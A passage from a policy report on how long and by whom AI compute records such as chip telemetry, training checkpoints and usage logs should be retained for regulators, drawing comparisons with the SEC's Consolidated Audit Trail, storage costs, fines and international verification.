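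Regulators could shorten the period if they had the power to freeze records. An order to preserve everything from the run, issued on the day the auditor found the violation, would protect the evidence during the investigation, so the ordinary period would need to last only 22 months. But investigators often don't know at first which records they need, so an order that covered one suspicious run might leave out another run on the same chips.

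### Violations that the first audit misses

The 34-month figure is correct only if the first audit finds the violation. If auditors instead re-examine old runs every year, and each audit independently has a 50% chance of finding the violation, then a retention period that allows for *n* audits has a probability of 1 − 0.5^*n* of being long enough. Each extra audit adds 12 months to the period.

| Period from the log's creation | Audits with time for a full investigation | Chance that one of them finds the violation |
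|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1 | 50% |
| Four years | 2 | 75% |
| Five years | 3 | 88% |
| Six years | 4 | 94% |
| Seven years | 5 | 97% |

The independence assumption is generous, because an auditor who accepted a false explanation one year may well accept it again the next. But the pattern should hold more widely, with the fourth and fifth years adding much more than the seventh. Keeping records for seven years, the period for audit workpapers, would be hard to justify on these numbers unless it cost almost nothing.

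The limitation period also supports keeping records for about five years. If Congress enforced a compute rule with civil fines and set no other deadline, the authorities would normally have five years to act under the general statute that applies to the SEC. For a violation on the last day of training, that period would end on 1 May 2032, 64 months after the first log. Keeping the records for five years from the end of training would match that deadline exactly. If each record had to be kept for only three years from its creation, the developer could delete the last training logs in May 2030, two years before the deadline. The SEC has created the same gap in the CAT.

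Records of how customers use a finished model need to be kept for less time, because there is no wait for training or release. On the same assumptions about audits and investigations, the period is 24 months.

### Keeping usage data for only a few days

Some violations come to light within days because a victim notices. Suppose a customer uses a model to break into another company's servers from 1 to 3 March 2028, and the AI company learns of it on 10 March. Keeping usage data for six months would probably be enough, since the AI company could copy the relevant records as soon as it learned of the break-in. If it kept usage data for only a week, it would already have deleted the records of the first two days and might be unable to reconstruct the chain of events for the incident report that the EU code requires.

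This makes one proposal for short retention look risky. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies keep prompts and other usage data for verification for perhaps only days, especially if checks find no discrepancies, because the data can include medical records or classified intelligence. That concern is reasonable, but a company won't know to keep data longer until something looks suspicious, and by then the data may have been deleted. The paper's other suggestions seem safer: large customers could hold their own logs, small ones could be exempt, and a verifier could choose a random sample for the company to keep.

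Even six months would be too short for chip telemetry, because outsiders may not notice that a developer trained a model on forbidden data or used more compute than it declared.

### What telemetry would cost to store

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and records 200 bytes about each chip every 10 seconds. That is enough for the time, the chip's identifier, utilization and power draw, and some network readings.

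100,000 chips × 8,640 records a day × 200 bytes = 173 gigabytes a day, or 63 terabytes a year

The 2026 public comment on the CAT gave Amazon's list prices as $276,000 a year for a petabyte in standard storage and $11,880 in the coldest tier. At those prices, a company that always keeps the most recent records would pay these amounts each year once its archive was full:

| Retention period | Data held | Standard storage | Cold storage |
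|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 32 terabytes | $8,700 | $370 |
| Three years | 189 terabytes | $52,000 | $2,200 |
| Five years | 315 terabytes | $87,000 | $3,700 |
| Six years | 378 terabytes | $104,000 | $4,500 |
| Seven years | 442 terabytes | $122,000 | $5,200 |

Baker and colleagues assume that renting a high-end chip costs $2 an hour. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $1.75 billion a year, and keeping even seven years of telemetry in standard storage would add less than 0.01%. Extending the retention period from three years to five would cost $35,000 a year in standard storage, or $1,500 in cold storage. The retention period for telemetry should therefore depend almost entirely on how long investigators need it.

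The conclusion holds under much less favourable assumptions. Suppose the company has a million chips, takes two readings a second and needs 2,000 bytes for each record. The volume rises 2,000-fold, to 126 petabytes a year. Keeping three years of records would cost about $104 million a year in standard storage, or 0.6% of the rental price of a million chips, and $4.5 million a year in cold storage. Most companies would have no reason to record so much, but a rule that required every reading a chip can produce could lead to similar volumes.

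A sensible rule would instead require frequent readings where they are cheap to store. Kimpson and colleagues' method for recognising AI training from electricity use needs at least two readings a second, but only from the meter for the whole facility. At 200 bytes each, those readings would total 13 gigabytes a year and cost less than $4 to store. The chips could continue to report every 10 seconds.

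Protecting the log would add more to the cost than keeping it for an extra year. Adding a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature to every record would enlarge the archive by 48%. Signing records in hourly batches would avoid most of that increase, but an operator could then alter up to an hour of readings before the chip signed them. Keeping a second copy in another place would double the cost, though neither measure would make the total large.

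### What checkpoints would cost to store

Each checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters might take about 15 terabytes, because the developer has to save the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Shavit notes that an auditor needs this state to repeat the training if the developer used a common optimizer such as Adam.

A developer that saved such a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would have 2,160 of them, totaling 32.4 petabytes. The table compares that with two smaller sets from the earlier example of an audited run: the 500 checkpoints the developer saved, and the 26 at the start and end of the parts the auditor repeated.

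| Checkpoints from one run | Size | Standard storage, per year | Cold storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 (hourly) | 32.4 petabytes | $8.9 million | $385,000 |
| 500 | 7.5 petabytes | $2.1 million | $89,000 |
| 26 | 0.39 petabytes | $108,000 | $4,600 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the run's 21.6 million chip-hours would cost $43.2 million. Keeping the hourly checkpoints for a year would add 21% to that in standard storage, or 0.9% in cold storage. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. A rule that effectively required standard storage, for instance by copying the word "immediately" from Rule 17a-4, could therefore make developers fight a duty they would otherwise accept.

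The retention period matters for checkpoints in a way it doesn't for telemetry. Under the 34-month timetable, checkpoints would have to be kept for 30 months after training ended. Keeping hourly checkpoints that long would cost $22 million in standard storage, half the price of the run, or about $960,000 in cold storage.

Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage costs but makes the audit more expensive, because an auditor repeats the training between one checkpoint and the next, and each of these parts is longer when there are fewer checkpoints. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the parts, the auditor needs to repeat 22 randomly chosen ones to have a 90% chance of finding a false one, since 0.9^22 is just under 10%.

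| | Hourly checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours to repeat one part | 10,000 | 43,300 |
| Chip-hours to repeat 22 parts | 220,000 | 952,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $440,000 | $1.9 million |
| Cold storage for a year | $385,000 | $89,000 |

The hourly checkpoints cost about $300,000 more to store for a year but save nearly $1.5 million on the audit. Shorter parts should also be easier to check, because hardware noise has less time to push the weights from the repeated training away from the originals. The advantage disappears if nobody audits the run, or if the developer must store every checkpoint for many years.

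A fixed number of years is therefore a poor way to regulate checkpoints. A better rule would require the developer to keep the full set until the auditor has finished, then only the checkpoints the auditor used. Keeping those 26 in cold storage for another seven years would cost about $32,000. The first half of this rule matches Shavit's proposal that the developer keep its checkpoints until an inspector has examined them. The second half would let another inspector repeat the auditor's tests later. But the developer would need the auditor's written confirmation before deleting anything, and a slow auditor could leave it with a large storage bill.

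The number of runs matters even more than the number of checkpoints. An inspector who finds part of a model's weights on a chip can't tell whether they came from a large run or a small one, so under Shavit's scheme a developer has to keep training transcripts for every run that used a sampled chip. If a company used all its 100,000 chips for runs like the one above, it would complete about 40 a year. Their hourly checkpoints would take up 1.3 exabytes (1,300 petabytes), more than the entire CAT. This is close to a worst case, since most training runs produce much smaller models, but it shows why a cheap way to prove that a run was small would be useful.

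The weight snapshots in Shavit's proposal could also take up a lot of storage. Chips would save one every ten days on average, so 100,000 chips would save 3.65 million a year. If each contained 20 gigabytes of weights, a year's snapshots would total 73 petabytes, while their hashes would total only 117 megabytes. The developer must keep the snapshots until the inspector has checked them against the hashes. With inspections every 30 days, it would hold about 6 petabytes at a time.

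The training data are small by comparison, at least for text. The EU code's form gives 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) as an example of a dataset's size. At four bytes each, they would take up 60 terabytes, as much as four checkpoints. Images and video would take up far more space. A rule could reasonably require the developer to keep the data in the order they were used in training, because an auditor who has only the checkpoints can't repeat any of the training.

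Prompts and answers are cheap to store briefly. Baker and colleagues calculate that keeping usage data for a month would add around 0.01% to the cost of running the model. They work out the monthly price per byte of a 2-terabyte disk used for 12 months, then compare it with the cost of processing each byte on a rented chip. Their figures actually give 0.019% for a month, so keeping the data for three years would add about 0.7%. Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete prompts early.

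### Costs beyond storage

The CAT is far larger than any telemetry archive described here. Three years of records from 100,000 chips would take up 189 terabytes. Later projections for the CAT were 820 to 830 petabytes, over 4,000 times as much. At one record every 10 seconds, the chips would produce 315 billion records a year, while brokers and exchanges reported 154 trillion events in 2024. It would take about 49 million chips to produce that many records in a year.

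Storage made up only about 40% of the CAT's cloud fees in 2025. The fees also covered processing, and came to 88 cents per million events in 2024. If a compute regulator paid the same rate, 315 billion records would cost about $278,000 a year, over five times the price of keeping three years of these records in standard storage. The rate may not suit compute records, because chip readings are simpler than trading orders and a small system would get smaller discounts. It is still a better guide to the cost of a working database than the price of storage alone.

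Some of the extra work would come from linking telemetry to customers. A utilization reading shows that a chip was busy at noon, but not who was using it. To calculate a customer's total, an investigator has to match the chip and time with the provider's record of which jobs ran on which machines. These job records take up little space and would be easy to overlook. If a provider kept telemetry for five years but job records for only one, four years of telemetry would be nearly useless. A compute rule should therefore require providers to keep both for the same period.

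Most customers of a cloud provider will never come near a reporting threshold, so the provider can leave their records unlinked unless an inspector asks for them to be linked, much as the CAT now produces provisional linked data only on request.

Keeping corrected records alongside the originals can multiply the storage needed. If a sensor fails for a week, the operator should keep both the faulty and the corrected readings so that an inspector can check the correction. The CAT also keeps several versions of its data. A compute archive that kept raw, corrected and linked versions of every record would need about three times as much space as one that kept only the raw version. Keeping the raw version and a list of changes would avoid most of the increase.

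Searching records in cold storage adds to the cost of keeping them. An investigator might want data on every chip that one customer used in March 2028, but the system would naturally store telemetry by chip and date. Someone would have to build an index by customer, or restore the whole month from cold storage and search it. A month of telemetry for 100,000 chips is about 5 terabytes, which is manageable. For checkpoints, the auditor's list serves as the index. The largest search cost is likely to be staff. At the SEC's rate of $78 an hour, one compliance employee costs $140,000 a year, which is more than the cost of keeping seven years of telemetry in standard storage.

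Growth makes all these estimates unreliable. The CAT eventually needed about 28 times the storage in its original plan. If the telemetry estimate were too low by the same factor, a three-year archive would cost $1.5 million a year in standard storage, still less than 0.1% of the price of renting the chips. But the same error would raise the cost of keeping one run's hourly checkpoints in cold storage for a year from $385,000 to $10.8 million, a quarter of the cost of the run.

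If a company's telemetry doubles every year, most of its archive is always recent, so keeping records for six years instead of three would enlarge the archive by only an eighth. With the latest year's data as 1 unit, three years take up 1.75 units (1 + ½ + ¼) and six years take up 1.97. A company that wanted to cut its storage bill would save far more by recording less often, or by moving old data to a cheaper tier, than by deleting the fourth, fifth and sixth years.

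## Who should hold compute records, and could the duty be enforced?

Telemetry costs so little to store that price should hardly affect who keeps it. The choice depends more on who might tamper with the records and what a thief could learn from them.

### Four possible holders

The securities rules provide working examples of three ways to hold records, and the SEC's November 2026 proposal would add a fourth, a database the government controls directly.

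| Holder | Who could falsify or withhold records | What a breach would expose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer or data-centre operator, as under Rule 17a-4 | Its own staff | One company's records, perhaps including checkpoints | The company |
| Its auditor, as under Sarbanes-Oxley | The developer, by supplying false records; the auditor, to hide careless work | Selected records of each client | The developer, through the audit fee |
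| Industry-run database, like the CAT today | The reporting company; the database's staff | Every company's reports | The companies, under a formula they may fight over |
| Government-run database, like the CAT under the SEC's proposal | The reporting company; officials | Every company's reports | The legislature, which may recover the money from the companies |

Under any of these arrangements, a company can falsify a record before handing it over. The arrangements differ in how long the company has to change a record that was originally true. A developer that keeps its own telemetry has the whole retention period, unless it uses locked storage. If it had to report to a central database by the next morning, as brokers do, it would have less than a day. If an auditor first sees the records after a 90-day run, the developer has up to three months to change them, so it should deposit hashes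 during the run.

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider is a better holder of the records than the developer because it usually has less to hide, although it won't want to lose a large customer. Some providers have also invested in the developers they serve, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic. Some developers have no outside provider. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designed.

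An auditor keeps only the records it tested, so it is most useful as a second source of evidence. A regulator could make the auditor more independent of the developer by choosing the auditor and collecting the audit fee itself.

An industry-run database would suit AI badly. The CAT's owners have a legal duty to police their members, but the AI industry has no equivalent of FINRA. A few competitors would have to guard each other's secrets and agree on how to split the costs. The CAT's funding disputes show that splitting costs can go badly. In January 2026, Citadel Securities was seeking the return of $119 million in fees that it said the operators had collected unlawfully, according to Law360's *CITADEL SECURITIES LLC v. CONSOLIDATED AUDIT TRAIL, LLC*.

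The owners of a shared database may also try to avoid paying for a breach. The CAT's owners asked the SEC to let them limit their liability, and the SEC refused in 2021. Mondaq's *SEC Disapproves CAT LLC's Proposed Limited Liability Provisions* reports that the SEC considered how a limit would affect the owners' incentive to invest in security, as well as criticism that they had concentrated on outside hackers and neglected misuse by their own staff. A compute rule should likewise make whoever controls a database's security liable when that security fails.

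A government-run database avoids the quarrels among owners, but regulators lose records too. The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2025 that the agency had lost nearly a year of texts from the government phone of Gary Gensler, then its chairman. The missing texts ran from October 2022 to September 2023, when the SEC was also fining banks for losing theirs. The SEC's technology staff had introduced an automatic policy that they did not understand well, and it wiped the phone. They then reset the phone, which destroyed the remaining chance of recovering the texts.

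A single phone without a backup is much easier to lose than a database with several copies, so the episode is weak evidence about the CAT's reliability. But it is a good reason to make companies keep their copies even after they have reported to the government, since only the companies, and not the regulator, can expect a fine for losing records.

### The Texas lawsuit

Critics of the CAT say the government should not have such a database at all. In April 2024, two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, sued the SEC in federal court in Texas. They argued in a proposed class action that the CAT exposed tens of millions of Americans' personal information to a possible breach, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. DeFi Education Fund's *Amicus Brief re. Davidson v. SEC* lists the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments as the constitutional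 grounds. These protect free speech and association, bar unreasonable searches, and guarantee due process. The plaintiffs also say that Congress never authorised the system.

The SEC replied that shutting down the CAT 12 years after its creation would harm the public and not help the investors. In October 2024, Judge Alan Albright of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to halt data collection while the case continued. In his *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he accepted that some factors favoured the plaintiffs, but found that an injunction would "overwhelmingly harm" the regulated firms, the public and the legal system. He did not decide whether the CAT was constitutional.

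The case has made little progress since. The law firm Katten reports that in July 2025 the judge granted the SEC's request to pause it until 15 January 2026 so that the agency could finish reviewing the system. According to Law360, the SEC then sought more time, and the plaintiffs opposed the request. On 22 July 2026 their lawyers were still asking the court to end the delays, as the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) shows. The DeFi Education Fund, which filed a brief on the plaintiffs' side, lists the case as settled. That is hard to reconcile with the July statement or with the Washington Examiner's *The SEC’s CAT has hidden in alleys long enough* (2026), an opinion article published nine days later that treats the case as ongoing. Brokers have had to keep reporting throughout.

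The plaintiffs' lawyers also claim that regulators can search the database "forever". That is an overstatement, since most CAT data can now be deleted after three years. The claim could still be true of copies that regulators download.

### Removing the names

The SEC has removed much of the personal data that prompted the lawsuit. Under the original plan, brokers would have reported customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2020 the SEC waived that requirement and asked instead for names, addresses and years of birth. In February 2025 it stopped requiring those details for most Americans too. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued on 13 January, extended the change to foreign customers and companies and required the operator to delete the details it already held.

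Regulators can still follow one customer across many brokers by using a code derived from the customer's social security number. The broker converts the number into a first code and sends that to a separate part of the CAT, which converts it again, so the CAT never receives the number itself and the broker never learns the final code. An investigator who wants a name looks up the account's identifier and asks the broker that reported it.

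The SEC expects the change to save $7 million to $9 million a year. Some in the industry would go further and scrap the codes, but the New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that exchanges need them to do their regulatory work. It argued that without them, regulators would send brokers more blue-sheet requests.

Order histories are sensitive even without names because they can reveal a firm's trading strategy. SIFMA objects that regulators can download large amounts of CAT data into their own systems, which gives hackers more places to attack. It wants regulators to analyze the data in a secure workspace that prevents bulk downloads. It also complains that outside experts can't suggest improvements to the CAT's security practices because those practices are secret, although it accepts that the secrecy may be justified.

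Officials might also misuse the data. In April 2026 the SEC asked how to prevent someone at the agency or an exchange from monitoring a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Users already need individual logins, and the system logs their activity. The SEC asked whether AI could detect misuse in those logs, and whether it should publish the number of users and their purposes. According to National Law Review, the SEC's November proposal would state in the rule that only authorised regulatory staff may use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

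### The case for keeping the CAT

Better Markets (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the system, in a letter urging the SEC not to weaken it further. In one case it cites, the SEC accused Zachary Stevenson of making over $380,000 from spoofing, or placing orders he planned to cancel. He sometimes used accounts at different brokers or in other people's names. Another case involved a company that helped clients with public filings. The SEC accused two of its employees of trading on the clients' secrets at least 13 times, for more than $2 million.

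The SEC's announcements support the claim that its staff used CAT data in these investigations. They don't establish Better Markets' stronger claim that the SEC could not have uncovered such misconduct without the CAT. The Stevenson case is still a strong example, because linking accounts at several brokers is what the CAT does best.

On privacy, Better Markets relies on *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records he had given to his bank. Investors similarly give their orders to brokers. But the government in *Miller* wanted one suspect's records, whereas the CAT collects every investor's. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records even though a phone company held them, partly because they revealed so much about a person's life. Trading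 records reveal less, so the SEC may well win, but *Miller* alone doesn't settle the question.

Better Markets also argues that removing names does little for security, because a hacker could get them from the banks and brokers anyway. This underrates the danger of a central database, since a single breach of the original CAT could have exposed the customers of every broker rather than just one. Its more convincing argument is that the SEC could have required stronger encryption instead. The SEC rejected that option partly because of the cost to the industry.

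### The secrets in compute records

Apart from users' prompts, compute records contain little personal data in the ordinary sense, but they contain commercial secrets, which can include a customer's identity. If a drug company suddenly rents 5,000 chips, its rivals may guess that it has started a large AI project. An intelligence agency might not want anyone to know that it was a customer.

Model design is more valuable. Someone who stole a checkpoint would have the whole model, and even telemetry could give a skilled engineer clues about how a developer divides work between machines. The more detail a regulator collects to tell training from other work, the more a thief could learn about how the developer trains its models.

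Training run schedules are sensitive for a shorter time. A competitor that knew a developer had begun a 90-day run on 10,000 chips could estimate when the next model would be released. If the developer's shares were publicly traded, a dishonest official with the same information could trade on it.

The CAT's practice of replacing names with codes would work less well for compute records. Codes protect investors because there are so many of them, but only a few companies can use 100,000 chips for months, so anyone who saw a coded record of such a run could probably guess whose it was. Codes would give good protection to the thousands of smaller customers, whom a regulator has the least reason to watch.

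### Could hashes replace the records?

A regulator that wanted to hold fewer secrets could collect only hashes of the records. A thief who stole the hashes would get no model and no readable schedule.

Hashes hide a secret only if nobody can guess it. There are at most a billion nine-digit social security numbers, so a thief with a modern graphics card could hash every one in seconds and look for a match. A utilization reading is even easier to guess, because there are only 101 whole percentages, and a thief who knew the chip's identifier and the time could try them all. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. The developer then has to keep the random number as carefully as the record, since an inspector can't check the hash without it.

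Regulators also can't search or add up hashes. Suppose the law sets a reporting threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations, and a customer performs 3.1 × 10^25 at one cloud provider and 2.5 × 10^25 at another. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither amount does on its own. A regulator with only hashes couldn't detect this. If each provider sent a short summary with the number of operations and a shared customer code, the regulator could match the records and add up the operations.

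The two methods work well together. A provider could deposit the hash of a run's summary on the day the run ended, then hand over the summary six months later, when the schedule had lost most of its commercial value. The regulator would know from the hash that nobody had changed the summary. But nobody could discover a violation from the summary during those six months, and a drafter would have to allow for that delay in the retention period.

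The best holder therefore depends on the record. Checkpoints and raw telemetry should stay with the developer or cloud provider, because a central copy would be an extremely valuable target. Summaries can go to the government, since it needs them from every company at once. The auditor should keep the evidence for its own tests. A developer that wanted to falsify the history of an audited run would then also have to deceive or corrupt the government and the auditor.

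### What enforcement depends on

It does not matter who holds the records if a company can ignore the duty without consequences. Securities rules depend on four conditions, which are only partly met for AI compute.

| Condition | In securities | For AI compute now | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Brokers must register before they do business | Developers of the largest models must notify the EU | A directory of chip owners |
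| Routine examinations | The SEC and FINRA examine brokers periodically | The EU can demand documents and test models | Random chip inspections; accredited auditors |
| Independent traces | Other brokers and the exchange also record the trade | Cloud bills, for rented chips only | Chip sales records; power data; standardised cloud billing |
| Exclusion | The SEC and FINRA can suspend or expel a firm | The EU can order a model off its market; the US can deny chips to foreign buyers | Loss of access to chips or cloud services |

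The SEC knows whom to examine because firms must register with it. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold. No US federal law requires AI developers to register, but New York requires it of the developers its RAISE Act covers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These duties apply to developers rather than to everyone who owns many chips, so a company could avoid them by hiding a training run. Shavit's directory of chip owners would be harder to avoid because it is based on who owns the hardware.

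Examinations are the easiest condition to create, since a legislature can give an agency the power and money to conduct them. The EU can already investigate when it chooses, but it has no regular schedule of compute inspections.

A harder problem is that no one outside the developer may have a record of a hidden training run. If a broker hides a trade, the other side's broker and the exchange still have records of it, but a training run in a developer's own data centre may involve no other party. The proposed substitutes for these independent records can supply outside evidence, but none of them covers every case.

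Chip makers' sales records can reveal undeclared hardware. If a manufacturer sold a company 120,000 chips and the company declares 100,000, an inspector can ask what happened to the rest. The company may have resold or scrapped them, so the inspector would need records of that too. Smuggled chips might not appear under the right buyer's name. If a developer designs its own chips, the inspector would need records from the factory that made them.

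Electricity use can reveal when an operator is using declared chips that it reports as idle. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 kilowatts when idle, including its share of the cooling. If the operator reports that 10,000 chips are idle, the site should draw 130 megawatts. If those chips are training a model, it will draw 140. An inspector could see the extra 10 megawatts on the utility's meter, which the operator doesn't control.

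The meter would be much less useful for detecting a small run. Shavit's example of a year-long run on 314 chips would add only about 0.3 megawatts, or 0.2% of the site's power, and extra cooling in a warm week could mask that increase. Random inspection of the chips would work better.

Cloud bills are the compute records most like those of a securities trade, because the provider and the developer each have a reason to correct the other's mistakes. The provider wants to be paid for every hour used, and the developer doesn't want to be charged for more. This safeguard disappears if the two collude or are the same company.

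A regulator could make concealment difficult by combining these sources, because a false log would have to match the sales records, power meter readings and bills. A compute rule should set the same retention period for all these records.

### Would fines deter the largest developers?

The usual SEC penalty for a large bank in the off-channel campaign was $125 million. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $125 million in less than 16 hours and would need about 12 days to take in the $2.2 billion that the SEC collected from all 104 firms. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for Anthropic. Revenue is not profit, so a company that spends heavily to grow might feel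 a fine more than these comparisons suggest.

Fines that small can still change behaviour. JPMorgan Chase's $125 million penalty was an even smaller share of its 2021 revenue, about $120 billion, than the same fine would be of OpenAI's. Yet the campaign seems to have strengthened compliance, perhaps because the banks' regulator could also restrict their business. An AI developer that faced only a fine would have less reason to comply.

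A developer might also have more to gain from concealment. Suppose that concealing a run would let it release a model early and earn an extra $500 million in profit, and that the authorities have a 50% chance of finding out. A fine of $125 million would have an expected cost of $62.5 million, far less than the extra profit. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion for its expected cost to outweigh the profit.

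California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The EU AI Act is a much better deterrent because it ties fines to the company's size. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. On revenue of $70 billion, 3% is $2.1 billion, which would make the concealed run unprofitable at a 50% chance of detection. At a 10% chance, the expected fine would be only $210 million and the run would be profitable again. Spending on better detection may therefore deter more than raising the maximum fine.

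Exclusion is a heavier threat. An order to stop selling a model for 30 days would cost a company with $70 billion in annual revenue about $5.8 billion. But it would also interrupt work at thousands of businesses, so a regulator might hesitate to use it. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, many employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and public companies were left with four large audit firms instead of five. A ban on new training runs above a set size would be a more credible threat, because existing customers could keep using the current model while the developer lost ground to its rivals.

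Executives have more to lose from prison than their companies have from a fine. A provision like section 1520, which makes it a crime for auditors to deliberately discard workpapers, would apply equally to managers at a small developer and at the largest one.

### When the suspect is a state

All of this assumes that the government wants to find the violation. If a state secretly breaks an international agreement on AI training, we can't expect its own regulator to fine it. The government could order a company to falsify its logs, and it could classify the real ones and forbid employees to speak. A government-run database would then be the worst of the four arrangements, because the government that broke the agreement would hold the evidence.

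Other states would need evidence that the suspect could not change later. Data centres could deposit hashes of their records with an international body as they created them, and inspectors could ask to see the originals behind a random sample. The suspect also could not alter foreign chip makers' sales records, although a state that makes its own chips could avoid that check. A state could avoid inspection of its logs by building a secret data centre, since inspectors would have no log to request. They would have to find the data centre by other means, such as satellite images, electricity use or a whistleblower.

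Secrecy would also be a bigger problem. A state that used AI for military work would not let a rival read its run schedules, let alone its checkpoints. Inspectors might have to examine records inside the data centre, on equipment that both sides had checked, and leave with only a yes-or-no answer to an agreed question.

If a state broke the agreement, no court could impose a penalty. The other parties could restrict the state's access to chips, impose sanctions or abandon their own limits on training. They would want strong evidence before doing any of these, and a gap in the logs might have an innocent cause. The agreement could specify how large a gap would entitle them to inspect the site without first proving a violation.
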